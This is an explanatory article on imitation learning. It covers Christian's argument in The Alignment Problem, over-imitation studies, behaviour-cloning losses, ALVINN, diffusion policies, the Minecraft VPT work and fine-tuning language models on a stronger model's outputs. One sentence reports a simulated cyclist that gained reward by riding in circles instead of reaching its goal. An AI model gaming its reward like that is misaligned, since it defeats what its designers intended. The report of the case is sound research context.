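# Imitation learning as a way to produce AI behaviour: its cost, its safety, and its failures in unfamiliar environments

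## What is imitation learning, and what does Brian Christian say about it?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to copy recorded behaviour. Someone who can already do a task performs it while instruments record what they see and do. A learning program then fits a rule that produces similar actions in similar situations. Nobody has to write down what counts as success. Researchers have used these methods to steer cars, fly small drones along forest trails, choose moves in the board game Go, and train language models on example answers.

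### A car that learns to steer

Suppose a car has to learn to keep its lane. A person drives it along a road while a camera films the view ahead and a sensor records the steering wheel's angle, say ten times a second. The step-by-step recording of what the driver saw and did is a *demonstration*, and the driver is the *expert*. "Expert" here means whoever the learner copies, who may be a mediocre driver or another computer program.

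A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, or a probability for each possible action. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. For the car, s is the camera image and a is the wheel angle. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, produces a policy by supervised learning, which means fitting a rule to examples labelled with the right answer. Here, the examples are camera images labelled with the driver's wheel angle.

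The person then lets go of the wheel and the policy drives. One run with the policy in control is called a *rollout*, and the number of steps in the task is the *horizon*, often written T. A five-minute drive at ten decisions a second has a horizon of 3,000. During a rollout, the policy's steering determines which images the camera takes, as the person's steering did during the recording, so a turn taken slightly too wide leads to a next image slightly unlike anything in the recording.

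*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system encounters in use. In *policy-induced shift*, the learner's own mistakes, such as the wide turn, lead it into unfamiliar situations. In *environment shift*, the world differs from the one in the training data, for example because of snow, a closed lane or another country's road markings. A car that copied its driver perfectly on the training road would never suffer policy-induced shift there, but it could still make mistakes in the snow.

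Two other ways of teaching the car use a reward, a number that measures how well it is driving. In *reinforcement learning*, the programmer supplies the reward (points for progress, a penalty for leaving the lane) and the system finds by trial and error which actions raise the total. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program estimates from the expert's driving which reward the expert seems to be pursuing, then searches for behaviour that earns it.

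### Christian's case for "do what I do"

Brian Christian is a nonfiction writer with a background in computer science and philosophy. His book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) introduces general readers to research on making machine-learning systems do what people want. The chapter on imitation opens the last part of the book, after long chapters on reward and its hazards. *[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian* quotes the passage in which Christian reverses the usual question of reinforcement learning and asks, given the behaviour we want, "how do we structure the environment's rewards to bring that behavior about?"

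Christian's examples suggest that people are bad at writing reward functions. In one, a simulated cyclist collected more reward by riding in circles than by reaching its destination. In a podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris (2021) published as *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, Christian reasons that if building a reward function by hand is unsafe, the simplest alternative is to tell the machine "Do what I do." The machine then has no written reward whose loopholes it could exploit.

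Somebody must still decide whom to copy, however. Christian raises this difficulty when he discusses Tesla, which he says compares its software's choices with those of the people driving its cars. The company has to keep bad drivers out of the training data, but anyone with a formal model of good driving would already have solved the problem. Christian suggests discarding statistical outliers, though this would presumably exclude some unusually good drivers as well.

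SuperSummary's *The Alignment Problem*, a study guide to the book, lists three advantages that Christian finds in human imitation, as against trial and error or explicit instruction, before he turns to machines:

- Efficiency: the learner profits from experience that someone else has already paid for.
- Safety: the learner can skip many of the failures that trial and error involves, which matters a good deal when the failures are car crashes.
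- Access to skills that are hard to put into words. Most drivers can hold a lane and few could state the rule they follow.

Christian's main example of imitation learning in machines is ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau used to steer a vehicle along a public highway in the early 1990s. Christian says in the interview that modelling three-dimensional space and the dynamics of a car is hard, and that copying the driver gets you "pretty far" without such a model.

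Each advantage has a limit. A summary of the chapter from Hofstra University (2025) notes that the method needs more direct human involvement before it becomes resilient, which offsets some of the efficiency gained from fewer machine failures. Imitation can also teach skills that people can't describe only if somebody can perform them. Christian's own counterexample is a 2017 experiment by Jan Leike, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others, in which a simulated robot learned to do backflips. Nobody could demonstrate the movement with the robot's joints, but people could recognise a backflip. They compared pairs of video clips about 900 times, which took around an hour, and the program inferred a reward from their choices.

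According to the study guide's outline, Christian identifies three difficulties with imitation learning. First, small mistakes lead the learner into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger mistakes. Christian calls these "cascading errors". Second, the learner may lack the teacher's abilities, like the chess players Garry Kasparov describes who memorise a master's opening moves and then get stuck in a position they don't understand. Third, a learner that only imitates has trouble surpassing its teacher.

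Christian also warns in the interview that supervised learning by default reproduces whatever process generated its data. A company that screens job applicants with a tool trained on its hiring in the 1990s will tend to hire as it did then. He concludes that imitation is a worse choice in a world that is changing or that you want to change.

In the book's next chapter, Christian moves from copying behaviour to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals behind it. He argues for this move on the grounds that "often our goals are simpler than our actions." To copy a driver in heavy traffic, a system needs examples of passing, merging and many other manoeuvres, but the driver's goals fit in a sentence: don't hit anything, make progress, keep to the speed limit, stay right unless overtaking. Christian introduces imitation with experiments on children and chimpanzees that raise the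 same question of whether a learner should copy actions or the goals behind them.

### Children, chimpanzees and a useless hole

Horner and Whiten (2005) reported the original experiment in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*. They built two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. Each had a hole in the top behind a bolt and a hole in the front behind a small door. A human demonstrator first removed the bolt and poked a stick into the top hole, where it hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened the door, put the stick into the front hole and pulled out a reward. With the clear box, but not the opaque one, an observer could see that the first half of the demonstration was useless.

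Twelve wild-born chimpanzees aged two to six, living at a sanctuary in Uganda, watched three demonstrations before their first attempt and one more before each of two further attempts. Half started with the opaque box and half with the clear one, and then all switched. Sixteen children aged 41 to 59 months went through nearly the same procedure in Scotland, with a sticker as the prize instead of food. In a pilot study, the children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her, so in the main study she told them to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room.

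Horner and Whiten measured what share of all stick insertions went into the useless top hole. The medians were these:

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they could not see what it did and mostly dropped it when they could. Those that began with the clear box went on ignoring the top hole after the switch, apparently because they carried over what they had learned. In two control tests the same animals usually picked a rake that could touch the food over one that could not, and an open box over one with a transparent barrier, so they had the causal knowledge needed for the clear box. For the children, seeing inside the box made no significant difference. They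 also closely copied how the door was opened or the bolt removed, with every median at or near 100 per cent for the method the child had watched. The groups were small, with six chimpanzees or eight children in each, but later work supports the contrast. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports in its literature review that over-imitation is found in children and adults across cultures, with no evidence of it in other primates.

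Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, gave the behaviour its name. Their work also seems to be the source of one detail in Christian's retelling, that children go on copying the pointless step even after an adult tells them to leave out anything silly. Lyons and his colleagues gave that instruction, but Horner and Whiten did not. Christian leaves out a limit on the Lyons result. According to Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, who review 54 studies in *‘Over-imitation’*, five-year-olds in one of the Lyons experiments watched an adult perform useless actions on a second container beside the one with the prize. The children copied these actions when a bridge joined the two containers, but copying fell to the baseline rate when the experimenters broke the connection.

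Christian also says that five-year-olds "were even worse" than three-year-olds. The closest match for this claim is *Imitation of causally opaque versus causally transparent tool use* (2007), but its finding is narrower. After a live demonstration, both age groups copied the useless actions, whether or not the box was clear. They differed only when they watched a video, which carries less information. In that case the five-year-olds still copied the useless actions, while the three-year-olds left them out.

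### Copying with a theory of the teacher

According to Christian, the children are reasoning one level above the chimpanzees. The chimpanzee thinks the first step is pointless and skips it. The child knows that the demonstrator can also see it is pointless, and concludes that someone who still does it on purpose must have a reason.

Horner and Whiten considered something close to this as one of several explanations. They doubted that the children lacked usable causal knowledge or found the task too hard. They thought it more likely that children attend more to actions and chimpanzees more to results, and that children more readily treat an action as intended. An earlier study by Want and Harris gives some support to the point about intention, because three-year-olds left out a wrong move when the demonstrator said "Oops" after it. Similarly, when an adult operates a device with her head because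 her hands are full, 14-month-old infants tend not to use their own heads.

The evidence that children take account of intention is fairly good, but the evidence for Christian's particular chain of reasoning is weaker. Hoehl and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains the results. Lyons and his colleagues had proposed that children automatically see any deliberate action as causally necessary. That fits the broken bridge result, but it fits less well with experiments in which children copied useless actions performed after the prize was already out of the box. Those children seem to have treated the actions as a rule of the game. Who is present also affects what children copy. In a study by Nielsen and Blank, two adults opened a box, only one of them with unnecessary steps, and the children copied whichever adult stayed in the room.

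*Social Learning in the Real-World* describes high rates of copying outside the laboratory, among both children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment. According to the paper, this is consistent with a strategy of copying everything first and refining later.

A cloned policy behaves like the children, but different things would make it stop copying a step. Trained on recordings of the puzzle box, it would tend to put the stick into the top hole whichever box it faced, because the demonstrator does so at that point in the recordings. An "Oops" would make no difference unless the training data included the word along with examples of people skipping the step after hearing it. What the chimpanzees did with the clear box is closer to inverse reinforcement learning, because they kept the demonstrator's goal but reached it in fewer steps.

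Whether it is better to copy a person's actions or infer the reasons behind them depends on the situation. Suppose the driver of the lane-keeping car hugs the left edge of the road because the right-hand mirror is broken. A learner that modelled the driver's reasons would drop the habit in a car with two good mirrors. Suppose the driver also slows at an empty crossing because children come out of school there at an hour that no recording covers. A learner that found no reason for slowing might drop that habit too, and would then do worse than one that simply copied the driver. Wiblin makes the same point in the interview with an example from anthropology, in which people who skip a traditional step in preparing food because they see no use in it can slowly poison themselves. Behaviour cloning keeps both of the driver's habits because its data contain only images and wheel angles, not the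 driver's reasons.

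## How does behaviour cloning turn demonstrations into behaviour?

Behaviour cloning treats driving as the task of predicting, from a camera image, what the driver did with the steering wheel. Producing a policy this way takes four steps.

1. The demonstrations supply a list of N pairs, each made up of an observation s and the expert's action a.
2. The designer chooses a *policy class*, the set of rules the program may search through. For a neural network, this means every possible setting of the connection strengths, or weights, in a network of a given size and shape.
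3. The program adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the policy predicts the recorded actions.
4. The policy takes control for a rollout.

The third step only compares predictions with recordings, so training can finish before the policy has ever moved the car. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures the finished policy against its expert and, for most of its analysis, assumes that the policy class contains the expert's own policy. A small network surely can't represent everything a human driver does, but it may be able to represent a rule that comes close on an ordinary road.

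### What the loss does when experts disagree

The simplest loss counts mistakes. The *classification error* is

(1/N) Σ 1[π(sᵢ) ≠ aᵢ]

where the bracketed term equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Foster and colleagues start from this version and mention other losses that can replace it. One is *squared error*, which suits actions that are numbers, such as a wheel angle, because a near miss costs less than a large one:

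(1/N) Σ (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

Another is *log loss*, which applies to a policy that outputs probabilities:

−(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Log loss is small when the policy gives a high probability to what the expert did. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, an exact copy of the expert minimises all three losses.

Suppose, however, that a crate has fallen in the middle of the lane. Half the demonstrators steer 10 degrees to the left of it and half steer 10 degrees to the right, and the camera image is the same each time. Three candidate policies would score as follows:

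| Policy | Classification error | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10° left | 50% | 200 | infinite |
| Always straight ahead | 100% | 100 | infinite |
| Left or right at random, half each | 50% | 200 | 0.69 |

The policy that drives into the crate has the lowest average squared error. Going straight is always 10 degrees off, for a squared error of 100. Going left matches the expert half the time and is 20 degrees off the other half, for an average squared error of 200. In general, the average squared error of a prediction f is the variance of the expert's actions plus the squared distance between f and their mean. The mean is therefore the best prediction by this measure, even if no expert chose it. More demonstrations don't help, because they only estimate the mean more precisely.

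A policy that minimises classification error picks the most common action. If 51 drivers in 100 went left, the best policy under this loss always goes left. That policy gets past the crate but never takes the other route. The table shows that when drivers split evenly, a policy that uses both routes has the same loss as one that only goes left.

Average log loss is lowest when the policy chooses each action with the same probability as the expert. It equals the entropy of the expert's choices, which no policy can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the policy's probabilities equal the expert's. A policy that gives zero probability to something the expert did has an infinite loss, which explains the first two rows of the table.

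Log loss helps only if the policy class can express two separate options. Suppose the policy must output a bell curve over wheel angles. If the width of the curve is fixed at σ, the log loss of a curve centred on f is (a − f)²/2σ² plus a constant, so minimising it is the same as minimising squared error. If the width is adjustable, the best fit to the crate data is a curve centred on straight ahead with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. About 38 per cent of the angles drawn from that curve would lie within 5 degrees of straight ahead.

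Demonstrations can conflict because two drivers have different habits, or because one driver varies from day to day or has a lapse of attention. A driver may also have seen something in the mirror that the camera didn't record, in which case two identical images get different labels even though the driver acted consistently.

Averaging is less of a problem when there is a limited list of possible actions. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Christian describes how DeepMind trained part of AlphaGo, its Go program, on positions from strong human players' games. The training raised the probability that the network gave to the human's move. A Go board has a limited number of points, so the network can give each its own probability and doesn't have to average a move on the left of the board with one on the right.

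### ALVINN

The first version of ALVINN, the steering network that is Christian's main example of cloning, did not copy a person. In the 1989 paper *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained a network on 1,200 computer-drawn road images. Each was labelled with the turn that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, which a program could calculate because it had drawn the road. He wrote that he avoided real images because he would have needed a great many, in all sorts of conditions, and would have had to collect them again whenever the camera was repositioned.

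The network had 1,217 inputs: a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, an 8-by-32 laser range image, and one unit indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings. These fed 29 intermediate, or "hidden", units, which fed 45 steering units and one more for the brightness of the road. The network steered the Navlab, Carnegie Mellon University's converted Chevy van, at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

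The version that learned from a human driver had 4,950 connections, against about 36,600 in the first version. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau dropped the second sensor and the brightness unit, leaving 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 steering units. He had found that one sensor was enough for any one kind of driving.

Training took about five minutes. A person drove the van at around 4 miles per hour while the software paired the latest camera image with the person's steering direction. It added 14 artificially shifted and rotated copies of each image, put all 15 into a store of 200 examples, and adjusted the network's weights once on the whole store. About 50 rounds of this were enough. Without the store, a long straight stretch would have filled the training with nearly identical images, and the network would have lost its ability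 to take curves.

Pomerleau also had to remove examples from the store as he added new ones. In one version he discarded the ten that the network already predicted best and five more at random. Without the random removals, images from moments when the driver had briefly steered the wrong way would have stayed in the store for a long time, because the network had trouble reproducing the steering that went with them.

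The output coding did more than its size suggests. The 30 steering units stood for directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, trained the network to produce a hill of activity across them, centred on the driver's direction. The target for unit i was

xᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/10)

where dᵢ is the distance, counted in units, from the driver's direction. If that direction fell halfway between two units, both had a target of 0.98, the next ones out 0.80, then 0.54, and so on down. Pomerleau suggested reading the hill as a probability distribution over the correct direction. He preferred it to switching on a single unit because a slightly shifted road then calls for a slightly different output, which is easier to learn. To steer, the software found the most active unit and took the centre of mass of the hill around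 it, so the van could follow directions that lay between two units.

Pomerleau's later accounts report faster and longer drives, the longest of them in *Defense and Civilian Applications of the ALVINN Robot Driving System* (1994). *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* describes a network with only four hidden units. Pomerleau also compared a trained network with a human driver on 100 metres of bicycle path at 5 miles per hour. The network kept the van an average of 1.6 centimetres to the right of centre, with a standard deviation of 7.2 centimetres. The human driver averaged 4.0 centimetres to the right but was a little steadier, with a standard deviation of 5.5 centimetres.

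| Work | Source of the labels | Top speed | Longest drive reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ALVINN* | simulated roads | about 1 mph | 400 metres |
| *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks* | human driver | 20 mph | half a mile |
| *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* | human driver | 55 mph | 22 miles |
| *Defense and Civilian Applications* | not given in the abstract | 70 mph | over 90 miles |

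Some details in Christian's interview differ from these figures. He gives the image as "like 30 by 30" pixels, when it was 30 by 32. He also says that in "1990 or 1991 or something" Pomerleau drove a Hummer from Pittsburgh to Lake Erie for two hours without having to intervene. The papers of 1989 to 1991 contain no such drive. They describe runs in the van, whose hydraulic drive limited it to 20 miles per hour, and the longest runs ended after half a mile at a dead end or a difficult intersection.

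The 1994 abstract mentions the Humvees and the drives of more than 90 miles, but not the route or duration. *AVCS Research at Carnegie Mellon University* also reports drives of over 90 miles by the university's vehicles on public roads. Ninety miles in two hours is 45 miles per hour, so Christian's story is plausible, but its date is probably too early.

Other drives went worse. Time's *On the Road with ALVINN* describes a morning on a Pennsylvania highway when the system, driving at 55 miles per hour, lurched right across both lanes and then left onto the gravel shoulder. A graduate student took the wheel just before the car reached a ditch.

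Cloning supplied ALVINN's steering, and people programmed or performed the rest. As Christian says, ALVINN did not control the accelerator or brakes and did not change lanes. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks* describes a second network, trained on laser range images to swerve around obstacles, and a hand-written rule that let it override the road-following network whenever the second network's output was a sharp turn. A separate map module with its own rules was meant to choose the route. Pomerleau also found it more efficient to train one network for each kind of road than one for all of them.

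Later systems often controlled only steering too. *Automating Vehicles by Deep Reinforcement Learning using Task Separation with Hill Climbing* (2017) compares ALVINN with DAVE-2, a more recent network of about 250,000 parameters. Both learned by supervised training and only steer. DAVE-2 outputs a single continuous steering value instead of a row of units. That value can express only one direction for each image, so at the crate DAVE-2 would have to pick a side or go straight.

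### Choosing a side and keeping to it

ALVINN's row of units handles the crate better, even though Pomerleau measured the network's error by squared differences, because he squared the errors in each unit's activity rather than the error in the wheel angle. If half the examples have a hill of activity at the left end of the row and half have one at the right end, the average is two half-height hills with almost nothing between them. The software then steers by whichever hill is higher. The effect of a loss on conflicting demonstrations therefore depends on how the designer has coded the actions.

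A policy that represents both directions can still fail to settle on one. At a fork in the road, the 1989 network sometimes produced two widely separated directions, one for each branch. The steering command then often alternated between them, presumably because tiny changes in the image determined which was stronger.

A policy that chooses at random has the same problem. Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second and picks left or right at random each time. For the first half second the view of the crate hardly changes, so the odds stay even. The chance that all five choices agree is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in sixteen. Otherwise the car wobbles and loses time. The danger lies in the period before the car has moved clearly to one side. After that, the images should match those of the drivers who passed on that side, and the policy should keep going.

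An *action chunk* reduces this problem. The policy predicts several future actions at once, such as the next second of steering, and the car carries out some or all of them before the policy predicts more. With chunks of five steps, the policy draws left or right once in that half second instead of five times.

Predicting actions in chunks does not remove the averaging problem. The average of a five-step swerve to the left and a five-step swerve to the right is five steps straight ahead, so a policy trained to predict chunks by squared error still hits the crate. The policy needs a way to represent distinct whole movements. Giving each possible movement its own output unit, as ALVINN did with steering directions, is impractical because 30 directions over five steps already make 24.3 million sequences, and a robot arm's several joints would add many more.

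*Diffusion policies* and *flow-based policies* solve this by generating a chunk gradually from random noise. The flow version is easier to write down. Training takes a demonstrated chunk a and a list of random numbers ε of the same length, and mixes them:

z = (1 − τ)ε + τa

The number τ runs from 0, where z is pure noise, to 1, where z is the demonstration. The network receives z, τ and the camera image, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration, by minimising squared error. To act, the software draws fresh noise and moves it along the predicted direction in small steps until it becomes a chunk of actions. A diffusion policy works similarly. Its network learns to estimate the noise in a corrupted chunk, and the software removes that noise over several rounds.

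Squared error works here, although it failed at the crate, because it now averages over demonstrations that could have led to this particular z. Take a single wheel angle, noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and τ at one half, and suppose z is 5 degrees to the right. If the demonstration was a right turn of 10 degrees, the noise must have been zero. If it was a left turn of 10 degrees, the noise must have been 20 degrees to the right, which is about seven times less likely. The demonstration was therefore a right turn with a probability of 88 per cent, and the average over both possibilities is 7.6 degrees to the right instead of straight ahead. Further steps make the choice more definite, and a different draw of noise could have led to a left turn.

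These methods are now common in *vision-language-action models*, which are robot policies that output movements and are built on a pretrained image-and-text model. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, both from 2025, generate chunks of movement by flow matching, the training method just described. Other models, such as OpenVLA, stay closer to ALVINN's approach. They divide each component of a movement into a fixed set of values and predict one value for each component in turn, as a language model predicts words.

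The drawback of chunks is that the robot is acting on an old observation by the time it reaches the end of one. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes how a robot can carry out one sequence of actions while its computer works out the next, which hides the delay of a large model. Its designers must then decide when new observations should replace what is left of the old sequence. In the survey's running example, a robot told to wash a cup closes its gripper without securing the cup. If the robot were halfway through a long chunk, it would carry on to the sink with an empty gripper. Shorter chunks would let it detect the failure sooner, but they bring back some of the indecision that chunks were meant to prevent.

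### Language models as cloned policies

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a *token*, a word or a piece of one, and adding it to the text so far. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of its training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of existing text. The loss is log loss. For a text of T tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

−Σ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training a language model to predict the next token in a text is behaviour cloning. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the text. When the trained model writes by itself, it is performing a rollout, because each token it picks becomes part of its next observation. Foster and colleagues count text generation among the applications of imitation learning and include it in their experiments.

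*Supervised fine-tuning* resembles behaviour cloning more closely than pretraining does. It is further training on example responses, usually with the same loss. The observation is a user's request plus the answer so far, and the expert is the person or language model that wrote the example answer. Training programs commonly apply the loss only to the answer's tokens, because the aim is to copy the expert, not the user. The developer decides whom to copy, whereas in pretraining the model learns from careful and careless writers together and nobody picks them one by one. That choice raises the difficulty that Christian described with Tesla's drivers.

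Language models mostly avoid the crate problem. The model gives a separate probability to every token in its vocabulary, so if half the writers continue a sentence with "left" and half with "right", it can learn to give each word a probability of one half. It can also follow through on a choice more easily. Once it has written "left", the word is part of the observation for every later step, whereas a car that has begun to turn left receives an image almost identical to the one before.

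The likeness is weaker for observations. A camera behind the windscreen records roughly what the driver saw, but a web page doesn't record what its author saw, read or remembered before writing it. When a doctor looks at an X-ray and writes that the patient has a broken wrist, the model learns to predict that sentence from the preceding words alone. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to predict the expert's action from something other than what the expert observed. The same happens in fine-tuning when the person writing the example answer looks up a fact that the request doesn't contain. The example then trains the model to state the fact, whether or not the model has any way of knowing it.

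Authors delete sentences, move paragraphs and go back to fix the opening, but the finished text doesn't record these edits or the order in which the author wrote what remains. A driving log would be comparable if someone had removed every steering correction from it.

When a language model writes an essay, its next observation is always the existing text plus the token it just wrote. A car's next camera image also depends on the road surface, the wind and other drivers. This difference shrinks when a language model holds a conversation or operates other software, because the text then includes replies and search results that the model did not write.

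## Why is imitation cheaper than trial and error?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the learner has already tried, so a learner that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. The search for rewarding behaviour is called *exploration*, and in some tasks it would take impractically long. A demonstration lets the learner skip most of this search.

### Twenty steps and a single reward

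Suppose a robot has to open a safe with a sequence of 20 moves. At each step it has four possible moves, only one of them right, and it gets a reward only if all 20 are right. The number of possible sequences is

4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

so a robot that moves at random succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. At one attempt per second, it would wait about 35,000 years on average for its first reward. One demonstration shows it all 20 right moves.

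Most of the difficulty comes from the late reward. If the robot earned a point for each right move and could try again after a wrong one, it would need at most four tries per step, or 80 in total.

The comparison can also be made in bits. Choosing one move from four takes 2 bits, so the 20-move demonstration contains 40. A failed attempt rules out one sequence in 1.1 trillion, which provides about a trillionth of a bit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the argument more generally for language models, saying that one reward per attempt provides a roughly fixed amount of information however long the attempt is, while a teacher's signal on every token provides an amount that grows with the length. A reward that only marks success or failure provides at most one bit per attempt on average, when the learner succeeds half the time, and far less when the learner almost always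 fails.

The safe is an unusually easy case for imitation because the same 20 moves always open it. If the starting position varied, one demonstration would not be enough. The safe is also an unusually hard case for reinforcement learning because it lacks the rewards for partial progress that designers often add.

Even a poor copy of the expert can make reinforcement learning practical, as the odds for the safe show:

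| Chance of the right move at each step | Chance of opening the safe |
|---|---|
| 25% (random) | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million |
| 80% | 1 in 87 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 |

A robot that has learned from demonstrations to choose the right action 80 per cent of the time still fails nearly every attempt at a long task, but it succeeds often enough to improve by trial and error. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (Ivanov, 2022) describes demonstrations as a remedy when an agent must complete a long and precise sequence of actions to get its first reward. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games first, then with reinforcement learning.

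### No reward, no simulator, fixed labels

Imitation also saves the work of designing a reward, as Christian points out in arguing for "do what I do". Foster and colleagues add that training is often much more stable. Behaviour cloning uses a fixed set of recordings, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy usually collects its own data, so a bad update can make the next batch of data worse.

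Cloning also needs no attempts during training, so it needs no simulator. This matters most for physical robots. Gao and colleagues note that every real attempt uses time, equipment and energy, and often needs a person to supervise or put things back in place. A failed attempt may break an object or leave the robot unable to continue.

### Learning Minecraft from videos

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested how far imitation could replace exploration in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools. Their system used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, at 20 actions per second. Collecting one log from a tree this way takes 60 attack actions in a row, even if the player is already facing the tree. The team estimated that a naive random policy would have a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about one in a billion billion.

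The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers a player's action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than cloning the player, because the later frames show what the action did. The network identified 90.6 per cent of keypresses correctly in recordings it had not trained on.

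The team then found about 270,000 hours of video online, kept the roughly 70,000 that were usable, and labelled them with the network's guesses. They trained a policy on the labelled video by ordinary behaviour cloning. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors (GPUs), so it required a lot of computing even without exploration.

The cloned policy chopped trees and sometimes made a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 970 actions. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

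The comparison with reinforcement learning came next. The goal was a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game, although proficient players usually need more than twenty. The designers gave a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe, and started training from three different policies:

| Starting policy | Outcome of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
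| Cloned from the videos | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but never learned to smelt iron |
| Cloned from the videos, then again from early-game videos | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

The third policy made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of games and collected diamonds in almost 20 per cent. Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57 per cent of games, collected diamonds in 15 per cent, and made a diamond pickaxe in 12 per cent.

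Rewards for partial progress were not enough for the random policy, because even the first item on the list required a long, precise sequence of actions. The second policy seems to have had the same problem later in the list. Baker and colleagues think this policy was too unlikely to smelt iron by chance, even when it had the right materials.

Imitation made trial and error possible here, but the reinforcement learning stage still required a lot of play. It ran for about 1.3 million games, or 14 billion frames, which amount to roughly 194,000 hours of play, nearly three times the length of the videos. It also needed a *KL penalty*, which penalises the policy for moving its action probabilities away from those of the cloned policy. Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 games, probably because the policy lost copied skills before it reached the point where they would earn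 a reward.

The experiment gives strong evidence that imitation helps exploration, but the choice of controls accounts for part of the gap. Earlier systems with simplified controls had collected diamonds in about 0.1 per cent of 15-minute games. Baker and colleagues also found that the training loss did not reliably predict how well a policy played. They had to run policies in the game to measure progress, so imitation reduces the rollouts needed for training but not for testing.

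### Copying a chatbot

For language models, demonstrations can be even cheaper, because a stronger model can write them. By early 2023, several groups had fine-tuned small public models on answers from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

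At first the copies looked good. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and rated around 70 per cent of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Tests with known answers gave a different result. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, for two sizes of the public model LLaMA:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
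|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Broad imitation had made the models worse at answering factual questions, but it had also made them sound much more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the copy trained on the most data and 83 per cent for a second answer from ChatGPT. The crowd workers had apparently mistaken confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

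Gudibande and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, and that a comparatively small set of examples mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. The loss may also contribute because it counts every token. The tone and layout of an answer affect many tokens, while the fact that makes the answer right may take up only one or two.

Narrow imitation did better, as training on about 6,000 questions and answers generated by ChatGPT closed much of the gap on factual questions. Using a larger base model also improved the copies more than adding ChatGPT conversations did. The experiment is therefore evidence that imitation can't cheaply copy everything a stronger model can do, but it is not evidence against using that model's outputs to teach a particular skill.

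### Copying worked solutions

Work from 2025 onwards has had more success with mathematics, using demonstrations that include the reasoning as well as the answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a public 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with solutions written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 8 to 15 out of 30. That is a small test, but the model also improved on larger ones in mathematics and science.

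*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the price of that training at a few tens of dollars, which excludes most of the work. Muennighoff and colleagues first collected 59,000 problems and had Gemini solve them all. They then used other models to remove easy problems and sort the rest by subject. Training on 1,000 problems chosen at random from the collection gave an AIME score of only 36.7 per cent.

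A grader judged 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 chosen solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the wrong ones because they cared more about the reasoning process than the answers. They suggest that the model could already reason after pretraining and that the examples activated this ability.

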